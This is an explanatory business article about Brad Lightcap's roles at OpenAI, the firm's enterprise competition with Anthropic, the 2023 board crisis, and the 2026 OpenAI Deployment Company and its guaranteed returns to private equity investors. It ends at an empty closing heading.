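Much of the recent change came in July 2026. Annualised revenue from business customers rose 32 percent that month, mainly because of large companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). Total revenue rose 20 percent. If businesses had supplied 46 percent of revenue in June, those growth rates would have raised their share to 46 × 1.32 ÷ 1.20, or just under 51 percent, in July. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so an unusually good month can overstate revenue for the year.

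### The "code red" and the missing middle tier

OpenAI's position had been much less comfortable at the end of 2025. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would postpone other projects, including advertising, to improve it. Google's Gemini models were putting pressure on the chatbot, and Anthropic was winning over business customers, especially software engineers.

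Lightcap discussed the memo on stage in San Francisco on December 9. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reported that Lightcap described it as a common way for businesses to focus. "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing," he said. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed it after adding so many people and projects in the previous two years.

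He said OpenAI sold companies ChatGPT for their employees and the API for their developers, with little in between. It lacked a tool that ordinary employees could direct and that also had deep access to their company's systems. His example was a coding assistant that takes instructions from an engineer and works directly with the company's own code.

OpenAI already had such an assistant, Codex. A month earlier it had announced that Codex use had grown tenfold since August and that Cisco's engineers had adopted it. Lightcap presumably meant that OpenAI's offering was still limited. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was spreading quickly through companies at the time.

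OpenAI's own data suggest that it was losing business because of the gap. Forlini noticed a chart in its August 2026 study in which the total text its models produced for enterprise customers barely grew between October and December 2025. Yet OpenAI had just reported a 40 percent jump in seats. The periods overlap only partly, but many of the new seats seem to have brought little extra use. Output then rose steeply from January 2026. By April, Codex had 3 million weekly users, and Dresser was promising a single "superapp" that would combine it with ChatGPT.

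### Did OpenAI lose ground to Anthropic?

The most widely cited evidence comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Every month it calculates what share of its American business customers pay for each AI company's subscriptions or tokens. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reported that OpenAI was far ahead in October 2025, although it had slipped from a high in August. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Over the preceding year, Anthropic's share had quadrupled while OpenAI's had grown by only 0.3 percent, according to calculations from the same data in VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*.

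Anthropic was still ahead in the summer, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | Ramp |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Axios |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% | Сизов |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | Nearly 40% | Ramp; Сизов |

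Both companies appear to gain almost seven points between April and May. Ramp probably changed its method or its sample, since OpenAI had been losing customers until then, so the gap between the two companies within a month is more reliable than the rise from one month to the next.

The headline of Сизов's August 22 report nevertheless describes OpenAI as outpacing Anthropic, referring to the speed of growth. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had found that OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter and credited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 had disappointed. The full August figures did not confirm this. Anthropic's share rose to 43.8 percent and its lead widened, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

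Ramp's data are a seriously limited measure of the whole market. They cover more than 70,000 American companies, with a tilt towards technology firms, and leave out many large corporations that use other providers to manage their spending. They also count customers rather than spending, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. OpenAI's growth in July came mainly from big enterprises, which are the customers Ramp is most likely to miss. OpenAI could be falling behind among small technology companies while its sales to large corporations grow quickly.

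OpenAI has answered mostly with its own growth figures. The strongest was Friar's announcement that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue ahead of schedule. She also told shareholders that customers had stopped letting staff spend without limit on AI and now looked at what they got for their money, and she pointed to OpenAI's price cuts and to a new model that was 54 percent more efficient at coding tasks. All this shows that the business is growing quickly, but not that it is growing faster than Anthropic's. Axios described Brockman's aim as making OpenAI number one in enterprise adoption "ahead of rival Anthropic", which implies that OpenAI wasn't yet number one.

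Anthropic appears to be ahead on revenue. Investors expected its annualised revenue to reach between $100 billion and $120 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini summarised, while OpenAI's was $40 billion in August. That compares a forecast with a result, and Sacra warned that the companies' headline figures are not directly comparable because they account for sales through partners differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. For certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. On a hypothetical $100 sale where the cloud company took $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. A difference of that size would still explain only a small part of the revenue gap.

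Lightcap was COO for nearly all of the period in which Anthropic caught up, so he shares responsibility for the lost lead. Dresser joined as chief revenue officer only in December 2025. But the weakness Lightcap described that month was in the products, and his salespeople could not fix it without OpenAI's researchers and engineers. The surge in sales in July 2026 came three months after he stepped down as COO. His old team closed many of those sales, but it had better products to sell and a different leader.

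## How did his authority grow after 2023 and shrink in 2026?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, about three months after ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president hours later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, the board had told her the night before, and she phoned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman.

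Lightcap, by then chief operating officer, had no seat on the board, but he had to explain its decision to the staff.

### The memo of November 18, 2023

Lightcap wrote to employees on Saturday, and the full text appeared in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). He said the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that management had spoken to the board several times to find out the reasons. Murati had in fact known since Thursday night. He wrote that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

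Customers and investors would have wanted to hear that nobody had falsified accounts or leaked data. Employees had a different worry because Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had told them at a staff meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. Some took this to mean that the board thought Altman was developing the technology too fast, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Lightcap contradicted that interpretation by including safety in his list.

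He also tried to reassure staff, writing that Microsoft remained "fully committed" to the partnership and that Murati had management's "full support as CEO". He came closest to criticising the board in the next sentence, where he told staff that "we still share your concerns about how the process has been handled".

By Sunday, Lightcap, Murati and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon were among the leaders pressing the directors to resign and reinstate Altman. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to one person with knowledge of the talks. Kwon had written to staff on Saturday night that OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back, according to Fortune (2023).

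Microsoft was preparing for the talks to fail. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Lightcap had written his memo earlier that day and may not have known about the subsidiary. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost about $25 billion to take on OpenAI's staff. Lightcap gave the same figure in text messages that month, so Microsoft may well have been using his numbers.

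Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive on Sunday. A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, so Lightcap presumably had three bosses in three days. On Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board.

Lightcap's contribution to that result is unclear. In the final-day messages that GeekWire published, Altman discusses possible directors with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott of Microsoft, and Lightcap takes no part. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues also put great pressure on the board. The reporting supports only the claim that Lightcap sided with Altman early, while the outcome was still uncertain.

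### What the review and the trial added

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they found that the old board had not acted over product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. That matches most of what Lightcap had ruled out within a day of the dismissal. The lawyers also found that the old board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, which supports Lightcap's complaint about the process.

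Lightcap, however, blamed the dismissal on "a breakdown in communication," while WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman and concluded that the board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its reasons. Lightcap may have chosen the much milder phrase to calm people down, or it may have been all that the directors had told him by Saturday morning.

OpenAI commissioned the review and did not release the full report (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*), so outsiders cannot check the summary's conclusions against the interviews.

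Murati gave a more specific account in recorded testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. She said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he was at times deceptive with her and others. Yet she had been one of the executives pushing for his return. An executive could share some of the board's doubts about Altman and still want him back, perhaps because the company seemed likely to fall apart without him. Lightcap's support for reinstating Altman therefore doesn't prove that he thought the board's complaint was baseless.

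### March 2025: business and daily operations

Murati left OpenAI in 2024. Research chief Bob McGrew and research vice-president Barret Zoph announced their departures on the same day, and six months later the company had not replaced her as chief technology officer, according to NBC Miami's *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap's job to include business oversight*. By then, Lightcap was one of the longest-serving executives left.

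On March 24, 2025, Altman gave Lightcap the broadest role he ever held. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman wrote that Lightcap would oversee "business and day-to-day operations" and lead "global deployment", the work of getting OpenAI's technology to users. His duties included strategy, partnerships and infrastructure. Altman added that they had worked together for nine years and called Lightcap's work at OpenAI "extraordinary".

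The job also covered international expansion and the partnerships with Microsoft and Apple, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025). Altman planned to spend more time on the technical side, and Lightcap still reported directly to him.

The next day Nusca asked in Fortune's technology newsletter whether Lightcap could become OpenAI's next chief executive, since running the business and its daily operations is much of what a chief executive does. Nusca compared him to famous Silicon Valley deputies, including Steve Ballmer at Microsoft and Tim Cook at Apple, who both later succeeded the founders they worked for. The newsletter was light-hearted and cited no evidence that Altman planned to step aside, but it gives an idea of how outsiders saw the promotion.

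Some of what Altman announced was already in place. He also presented Mark Chen as chief research officer and Julia Villagra as chief people officer, but NBC Miami noticed that, according to their LinkedIn profiles, Chen had held his post since January and Villagra hers since June 2024. Lightcap kept his title, and his job had already included business, operations and partnerships. The clearest additions to his job were infrastructure and a larger public role, as Altman stepped back from part of his own.

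Infrastructure could have been a very large responsibility. In January 2025 President Donald Trump had announced Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to spend billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in the United States. Altman did not say whether Lightcap would run OpenAI's part of it. The promotion also did not return Lightcap to his original job as finance chief, which Sarah Friar, a former chief executive of the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor, had taken over in 2024.

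### Fidji Simo takes over the business side

Lightcap's enlarged role remained unchanged for just over six weeks. On May 7, 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a message in which Altman told staff that Fidji Simo would become "CEO of Applications" and report to him. Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Altman wrote that her group would bring together "existing business and operational teams", almost the same words he had used in March 2025 to describe what Lightcap would oversee.

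Press reports described Fidji Simo's job just as broadly. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* that her division would include all of OpenAI's products and business operations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that she would also be responsible for finance. Altman did not mention Lightcap in his message.

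Altman kept research, safety and computing power for himself, although he had assigned infrastructure to Lightcap in March. By August, Brockman was overseeing Stargate and similar projects, according to The Verge's newsletter *The power shift inside OpenAI*. Either Lightcap lost the data centres within weeks, or his infrastructure role had never included them.

Altman wrote that a leak had forced him to announce Simo's appointment a few weeks early. Recruiting the head of a listed company usually takes months, so he may already have been talking to her when he promoted Lightcap. If so, he probably never meant Lightcap to be the most senior person on the business side for long.

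Simo had experience that Lightcap lacked. She had helped build the Facebook app and its advertising business, and OpenAI would probably need advertising to meet its revenue targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* (2025). She had also taken Instacart public. Altman seemed glad to have less to manage. He told The Verge's reporter at a dinner that OpenAI was in effect a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research lab and a collection of new ventures, and said, "I can't run four companies."

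Simo started in August 2025. OpenAI had not yet settled who would report to whom, but *The power shift inside OpenAI* named Lightcap, Friar and product chief Kevin Weil among the executives she would probably oversee, along with the heads of marketing, policy, legal and human resources. She would be responsible for most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees. Lightcap was not among the five people the newsletter named as probably reporting to Altman, who included Brockman and Chen. It predicted that Simo's team would be hard to manage, partly because some members, including Lightcap, were already close to Altman.

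Later evidence suggests that OpenAI adopted this arrangement. When Lightcap changed jobs in April 2026, Simo announced the move as news from her own organisation and said he would now report to Altman, which she would not have needed to say if he already did.

### Denise Dresser takes over sales

Lightcap still ran the commercial teams after Simo arrived, but from December 2025 he had a senior deputy for sales. OpenAI (2025) announced on December 9 that Denise Dresser would become chief revenue officer, in charge of worldwide revenue strategy for enterprise sales and customer success. Before running Slack, she spent more than a decade building and leading sales organisations at its parent company, Salesforce. Simo was the executive quoted in the announcement welcoming her.

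Dresser was nevertheless to report to Lightcap, according to TechRadar's *Open AI poaches Slack CEO as its chief revenue officer*. Lightcap reported to Simo, who reported to Altman, so there were two people between Dresser and Altman. Dresser had sold to large companies for most of her career, while Lightcap was still working out how to do so when Aliisa Rosenthal, the earlier sales leader, worked for him.

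Lightcap kept his title and departments when Dresser arrived, and was still responsible for sales, partnerships and work with governments. But Dresser now handled the revenue strategy that he had overseen more directly before, and Simo was above them both. With Dresser in place, OpenAI could remove him from the reporting line between her and Simo without having to find someone to run sales.

### April 3, 2026: the move to special projects

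Lightcap's role changed less than four months later. *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026) includes the full text of a memo from Simo, by then CEO of AGI deployment. Simo wrote that Lightcap "has decided to transition into a new role focused on special projects". One of these was DeployCo, which later became the OpenAI Deployment Company. She called him "our go-to for complex deals and investments across the company" and said the move would let him put all his energy into that work.

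The memo also announced that Kate Rouch was stepping down as marketing chief to recover from cancer and that Simo was taking medical leave for several weeks. The table shows how the reshuffle divided Lightcap's work, based on Simo's memo, the December reporting line from TechRadar, and an Axios report that Kwon would take over the government work.

| Work | Before April 3, 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
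| Enterprise sales and customer success | Dresser, reporting to Lightcap | Dresser, reporting to Simo |
| Most of the chief operating officer's other duties | Lightcap | Dresser, reporting to Simo |
| Government work and OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with national governments | Lightcap | Kwon's strategy organisation |
| Complex deals and investments | Lightcap, alongside his other duties | Lightcap, reporting to Altman |

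Simo did not name a new chief operating officer. She chose Brockman to run the product side while she was away for several weeks, and Kwon, Friar and Dresser to share the business side. She did not choose Lightcap, though Altman had put him in charge of the business and its daily operations a year earlier.

### A demotion or a better use of his skills?

By the usual measures of an executive's power, this was a demotion. Lightcap lost his title and nearly all his staff, and his deputy took over most of his work. The change was more noticeable because OpenAI had closed a $122 billion funding round on March 31 and was preparing to go public, as PYMNTS reported. Companies about to sell shares want investors to know who runs the business, and Lightcap would no longer be one of those people. In July, The Verge's *Fidji Simo steps down from leading OpenAI's AGI work due to illness* reported that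 he had "stepped down" in April.

His new reporting line, however, suggests that he kept some standing. Lightcap had been working under Simo, and now he reported to Altman again. Simo's illness does not explain the change, because she kept Dresser reporting to her even though she was about to go on leave. OpenAI could have left Lightcap in her organisation with a smaller job, but it moved him directly under the chief executive instead. The Financial Times still described him as one of Altman's top lieutenants, according to PYMNTS.

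Bloomberg reported that one of Lightcap's main tasks would be a joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses. These firms buy and manage other companies, so an agreement with one of them can bring in many customers at once. Axios reported that the venture was valued at $10 billion before any new investment. OpenAI is unlikely to have given him a project of that size just to keep a departing executive busy, especially when it was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers.

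Simo's wording is weaker evidence. She wrote that Lightcap had "decided" to change roles, but she would probably have used that word in a memo to colleagues whoever first suggested the move. She also used it about Rouch, whose reason was her health, while the only reason she gave for Lightcap's move was his talent for deals. It is not clear from the published accounts who proposed the change or whether he could have stayed as chief operating officer.

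Simo's view that Lightcap was best at deals is also uncertain. She had worked with him for about eight months and was in a good position to judge, but she was thanking him when she said it. His earlier work as an investor and finance chief fits her description, but there is little public evidence of his dealmaking, and the court records of the Microsoft investments mostly show Altman negotiating. Lightcap's best-documented work at OpenAI was building a large sales organisation, which Dresser took over. Deals leave fewer public traces than sales teams do, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that Simo was wrong.

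On balance, Lightcap lost power over the organisation in April 2026 but kept Altman's confidence, and may have gained easier access to him. Altman could have valued him as a dealmaker but preferred someone else to run the business of a company about to go public.

Lightcap's demotion also began well before Simo's memo. He stopped being the most senior business executive when Altman hired her in May 2025, and when Dresser arrived that December, OpenAI had someone who could do most of the rest of his job. By the time he gave up the title in April 2026, other people already had much of the authority that Altman had announced in March 2025.

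## What was the Deployment Company, his last large project?

The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, sends engineers into other companies to build AI systems. OpenAI launched it on May 11, 2026, with more than $4 billion in investment. Lightcap was already managing it in April, soon after he moved to special projects, according to PE Insights' *OpenAI's 'DeployCo' wins $4bn from leading PE firms, FT says*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

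DeployCo was meant for companies that had tried AI but changed little about how they worked. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that the next stage of enterprise AI would depend on how effectively businesses used the technology. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, said the gap between what models could do and what people did with them had never been so wide, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, described a similar gap in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026).

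Both men worked for companies that sell AI, so they had a reason to blame slow adoption rather than the models. But Lightcap had said much the same while he ran sales.

### Forward-deployed engineers

Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, defined a forward-deployed engineer as a software engineer who alternates between working inside customers' teams and working on the main product. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, did more than any other company to shape the role, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. They also do some selling, since an engineer who has fixed one problem for a customer is in a good position to notice the next. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, put the pay at more than $188,000 a year.

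Before OpenAI set up DeployCo, it had its own team of more than 100 forward-deployed engineers, which Fournier had led for four years. 赵 reported that Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal programme, said one to five engineers usually join a customer's organisation and projects last from several months to several years.

### How an engagement works

To see what DeployCo adds, suppose the 5,000-employee insurance company from the earlier example had a successful trial of ChatGPT. Its employees now summarise claims faster, but each claim still takes three weeks to settle.

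OpenAI wrote that a typical engagement starts by diagnosing where AI could create the most value. At the insurer, the engineers might follow some claims from arrival to payment and find that most of the three weeks is spent waiting for missing documents, so faster summaries would barely help.

The engineers and the insurer's managers then choose a few workflows to rebuild. A workflow is the series of steps in a piece of work, such as checking a claim, requesting documents and approving payment. Each workflow needs its own connections to the insurer's data and its own tests, so a team of five can't rebuild dozens at once.

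Next, the engineers design, build and test the system at the insurer. They connect OpenAI's models to the claims database and the email system, and set limits on what the software may do. For example, the software might request a missing invoice by itself but need an employee's approval before paying anyone. The engineers can test the system on old claims for which the insurer already knows the right decision.

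OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* describes this kind of testing at the farm machinery maker John Deere. OpenAI's engineers reviewed hundreds of real cases with agricultural experts and built tests to measure the accuracy of the model's advice to farmers. OpenAI said the project helped farmers cut their use of chemicals by up to 70 percent. That figure is the best case, so the typical reduction may have been much smaller.

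Finally, the engineers take what they have learned back to OpenAI, which calls the cycle "build, prove, generalize". If several insurers need the same check for missing documents, OpenAI can turn it into a feature and sell it to all its customers. OpenAI said earlier projects had contributed to its toolkit for building agents and its tools for measuring model reliability. DeployCo's engineers also know which abilities OpenAI expects its next models to have, so they can design a customer's system to use them.

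This last step is good for OpenAI but could worry the insurer, which is paying for work that may later help its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) mentioned intellectual property concerns as one thing that could slow companies' use of AI.

### Tomoro and Northslope

Lightcap oversaw the hiring of dozens of forward-deployed engineers, according to PE Insights, but DeployCo needed many more. On the day of the launch, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had built systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the game developer Supercell.

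Tomoro was a London-based company founded in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026) called it OpenAI's unofficial deployment arm in Europe and the UK, and listed Mattel, another OpenAI customer, among its clients. OpenAI was therefore buying people who already knew its models, for a price it did not disclose. The purchase still needed regulatory approval, and The Next Web expected it to close in the second half of 2026.

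In July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders had come from Palantir. According to Axios, the deal would bring the number of forward-deployed engineers into the hundreds. OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its engineers.

The Next Web cited industry analysts' estimates that DeployCo would have between 2,000 and 4,000 engineers within three years. At Fore's figure of $188,000 each, their pay alone would be between $376 million and $752 million a year. The Next Web expected a total of several billion dollars, which would require OpenAI to pay engineers far more than Fore's figure or to have very high overheads.

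### Who put up the money

The private equity firm TPG led the investors. Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield were "co-lead founding partners", and the other backers included Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and the Spanish bank BBVA. The consulting firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested. OpenAI counted 19 partners but named only 15. *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, Advent's version of the announcement, named a sixteenth, Thrive.

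The consulting firms were surprising investors, because DeployCo does work that companies would otherwise hire them to do. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) suggested that they might want to learn about OpenAI's plans and pass the knowledge on to clients, or that OpenAI had persuaded them to fund their own replacement. Lightcap had argued nine months earlier that traditional integrators could not scale up AI projects, and Capgemini, one of the largest integrators, was among DeployCo's investors.

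Investors agreed to a pre-money valuation of $10 billion for DeployCo, meaning its value before their money came in. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) had reported the same figure in March. The $4 billion of new money raised the value to $14 billion. If OpenAI owned all of DeployCo beforehand, the outside investors bought about 29 percent (4 ÷ 14), which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it owns a majority.

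OpenAI itself would contribute much less, with $500 million at first and an option to add $1 billion later, according to the Financial Times report. It would also keep super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, so it could keep control even if its stake shrank. DeployCo named no customers when it launched (WinBuzzer, 2026), so most of the $10 billion valuation must have rested on OpenAI's reputation, technology and access to buyers.

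### What did OpenAI guarantee its investors?

OpenAI's launch announcement left out the most unusual part of the deal, a guaranteed minimum return for investors. In March, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI was offering private equity firms at least 17.5 percent. The firms would receive preferred equity, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders. On launch day, Axios reported the same guaranteed minimum and said the investors' profits were capped.

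Reuters did not say whether the 17.5 percent was a yearly rate. The Financial Times reported in April that it was, and that it applied for five years, according to PE Insights and Quartz (2026). Axios wrote in *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) that backers could leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI". On its own, that could mean a single gain over the whole period.

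The table shows what each reading would mean for an investment of $4 billion.

| Reading of the guarantee | Calculation | Investors receive in total, including their $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One gain of 17.5% after five years | $4 billion × 1.175 | $4.7 billion |
| 17.5% a year, paid out every year | $4 billion + 5 × $700 million | $7.5 billion |
| 17.5% a year, compounding until the end | $4 billion × 1.175⁵ | About $8.96 billion |

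The return is very unlikely to be a single gain over the five years, which would work out at about 3.3 percent a year. Vinn and Hu described the offer as significantly higher than typical preferred investments, and a private equity firm would hardly lock up its money that long for so little. The sources therefore support a yearly rate.

It is unclear whether the return compounds. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* calculated an exposure of up to $700 million a year, which assumes that it does not. A person quoted by the Financial Times called the money "patient capital, locked up for five years", and Axios also described investors leaving then. This suggests a payment at the end rather than every year, and returns paid at the end often compound. The $8.96 billion total is therefore plausible, but no published report confirms it.

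OpenAI also wouldn't necessarily have to pay these amounts itself. The guarantee is a floor, so OpenAI covers only the shortfall if DeployCo does badly. Suppose the return compounds and the investors' shares are worth $6 billion after five years. OpenAI would owe them the missing $2.96 billion. If the shares were worth $9 billion, it would owe nothing. (The $4 billion is itself an approximation, because reports describe the guarantee as an offer to private equity firms and don't mention what the consulting firms received.)

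OpenAI could afford $700 million a year. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the yearly sum would be less than 2 percent of revenue at that pace. But OpenAI was still far from making a profit, and the same money would pay about 3,700 engineers at the salary that Fore reported.

### The case for the deal

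OpenAI wanted private equity firms to help it reach customers. It didn't need their $4 billion, having raised $122 billion by the end of March. According to OpenAI, DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses around the world. A private equity firm often appoints directors to the companies it owns and influences their budgets, so a partner such as TPG can introduce DeployCo to businesses that OpenAI's sales team would otherwise have to approach one by one.

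Once a company has built an AI system into its daily work, it is much less likely to change supplier. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Vinn and Hu that AI companies were racing to "lock in" as many business customers as they could for this reason. OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic at the time, and any that Anthropic reached first would be hard to win over.

DeployCo can earn money by charging to install systems, taking a share of the revenue from products it develops and deploys, and co-owning new ones, according to a source familiar with OpenAI's financial plans. TPG partner Peter McGoohan expected the market for AI services to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars, 赵 reported, though his firm had just invested in DeployCo.

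Some people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the arrangement would also ease pressure on OpenAI's costs before its IPO, because DeployCo would pay for the engineers. This would probably help less than it sounds, because a company normally has to include a business it controls in its own accounts. Most of DeployCo's costs would therefore still show up in OpenAI's results. The outside investors would share any losses in principle, but under the guarantee, OpenAI would still bear much of that risk.

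### The case against it

At least two private equity firms turned down both OpenAI's venture and a similar one from Anthropic. One was Thoma Bravo, which specialises in software companies. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned whether the ventures would be profitable in the long run, and many of the companies the firm owned were already using AI tools. According to Vinn and Hu, other investors pointed out that large private equity firms could already deal directly with OpenAI without investing.

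This objection also applies to the figure of 2,000 businesses, which counts the companies the investors can introduce to DeployCo. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) described them as a "captive" customer base, but none of the reported terms requires them to buy anything. Some are probably too small to need a team of engineers, and others may already have a supplier.

The Next Web also doubted whether private equity firms were the right partners for this work. It wrote that they are generally better at restructuring a company's finances than at introducing new technology, and that large software projects at the companies they own have had mixed results. It gave no examples or failure rates to support this opinion. The concern is still reasonable, because DeployCo needs employees to change how they work, and an owner can make a company buy software more easily than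 it can get people to use it.

The Next Web was less convincing when it argued that the investors would take more of the profit than in a conventional deal if DeployCo did spectacularly well. Axios reported that their profits were capped, so OpenAI should keep a larger share in that case. The arrangement resembles OpenAI's capped-profit company of 2019, except that the 2019 investors could lose everything, whereas DeployCo's can't unless OpenAI fails to pay.

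The guarantee also makes the investors' enthusiasm weaker evidence that DeployCo's finances are sound. The Next Web argued in its launch report that firms like TPG would not invest $4 billion unless those finances made sense, but with a promised minimum return, they mainly have to believe that OpenAI will be able to pay in five years. Vinn and Hu's sources said private equity firms were also under pressure from their own investors to show they had a plan for AI, which gave them another reason to join.

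DeployCo could also turn into an ordinary consulting business. OpenAI can serve another million API requests without hiring anyone, but a team of forward-deployed engineers can work with only a limited number of customers at a time. If each project stays unique, revenue will grow only as fast as the staff. DeployCo would avoid this only if its engineers kept finding solutions that OpenAI could sell to other customers.

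### Anthropic's rival venture

Anthropic announced its own venture on May 4, 2026, a week before DeployCo's launch. Its main partners were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, and it planned to help mid-sized businesses use Anthropic's Claude models. Axios reported that no investor except Goldman Sachs could invest in both ventures, and suggested that both AI companies wanted the bank's help with their IPOs.

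The table compares the terms reported by Axios, Reuters and The Next Web.

| | DeployCo | Anthropic's venture |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Valuation | $10 billion before the new money | About $1.5 billion |
| AI company's stake | OpenAI has a majority and control | Anthropic has a minority stake, equal to those of the lead investors |
| Guaranteed return | 17.5%, reportedly a year for five years | None |

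The three main investors in Anthropic's venture put in $300 million each. Anthropic was apparently one of them, since it has equal standing with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. If so, it owns about a fifth of the venture.

Anthropic gave up control and a larger share of any profits, but it risks little beyond its own investment. OpenAI raised more money and kept control, but took on most of the risk of failure. OpenAI may have had to offer better terms because Anthropic was stronger with business customers. Vinn and Hu described OpenAI's offer as "a sweeter deal" in a contest for the same partners. OpenAI was also seeking nearly three times as much money, which may partly explain the better terms.

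### Results by the summer of 2026

According to 赵, DeployCo was still selecting its first customers at the end of July and planned to favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI. It can therefore have contributed very little to that month's jump in OpenAI's business revenue.

The best-documented success comes from BBVA, where an OpenAI engineer helped build a tool for analysing credit risk that the bank's own team had already worked on for months. The engineer proposed a new design in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60 percent to 80 percent. At that accuracy, a bank would still need people to check the results before deciding on a loan.

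BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, and the project was part of OpenAI's earlier engineering programme. It shows that an experienced engineer can rescue a stalled project at a bank that works closely with OpenAI. DeployCo still has to repeat this at hundreds of companies that know OpenAI less well.

Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said AI companies had the technical skill for this work but lacked access to boards and senior executives, and could not discuss in depth how to transform a business. OpenAI replied that it regularly talked to boards about AI strategy. It was also investing $150 million in a network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture, to help with sales and installation. Microsoft and Amazon had announced plans for forward-deployed engineers too, so DeployCo would have to compete for staff as well as customers.

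### What was Lightcap's part?

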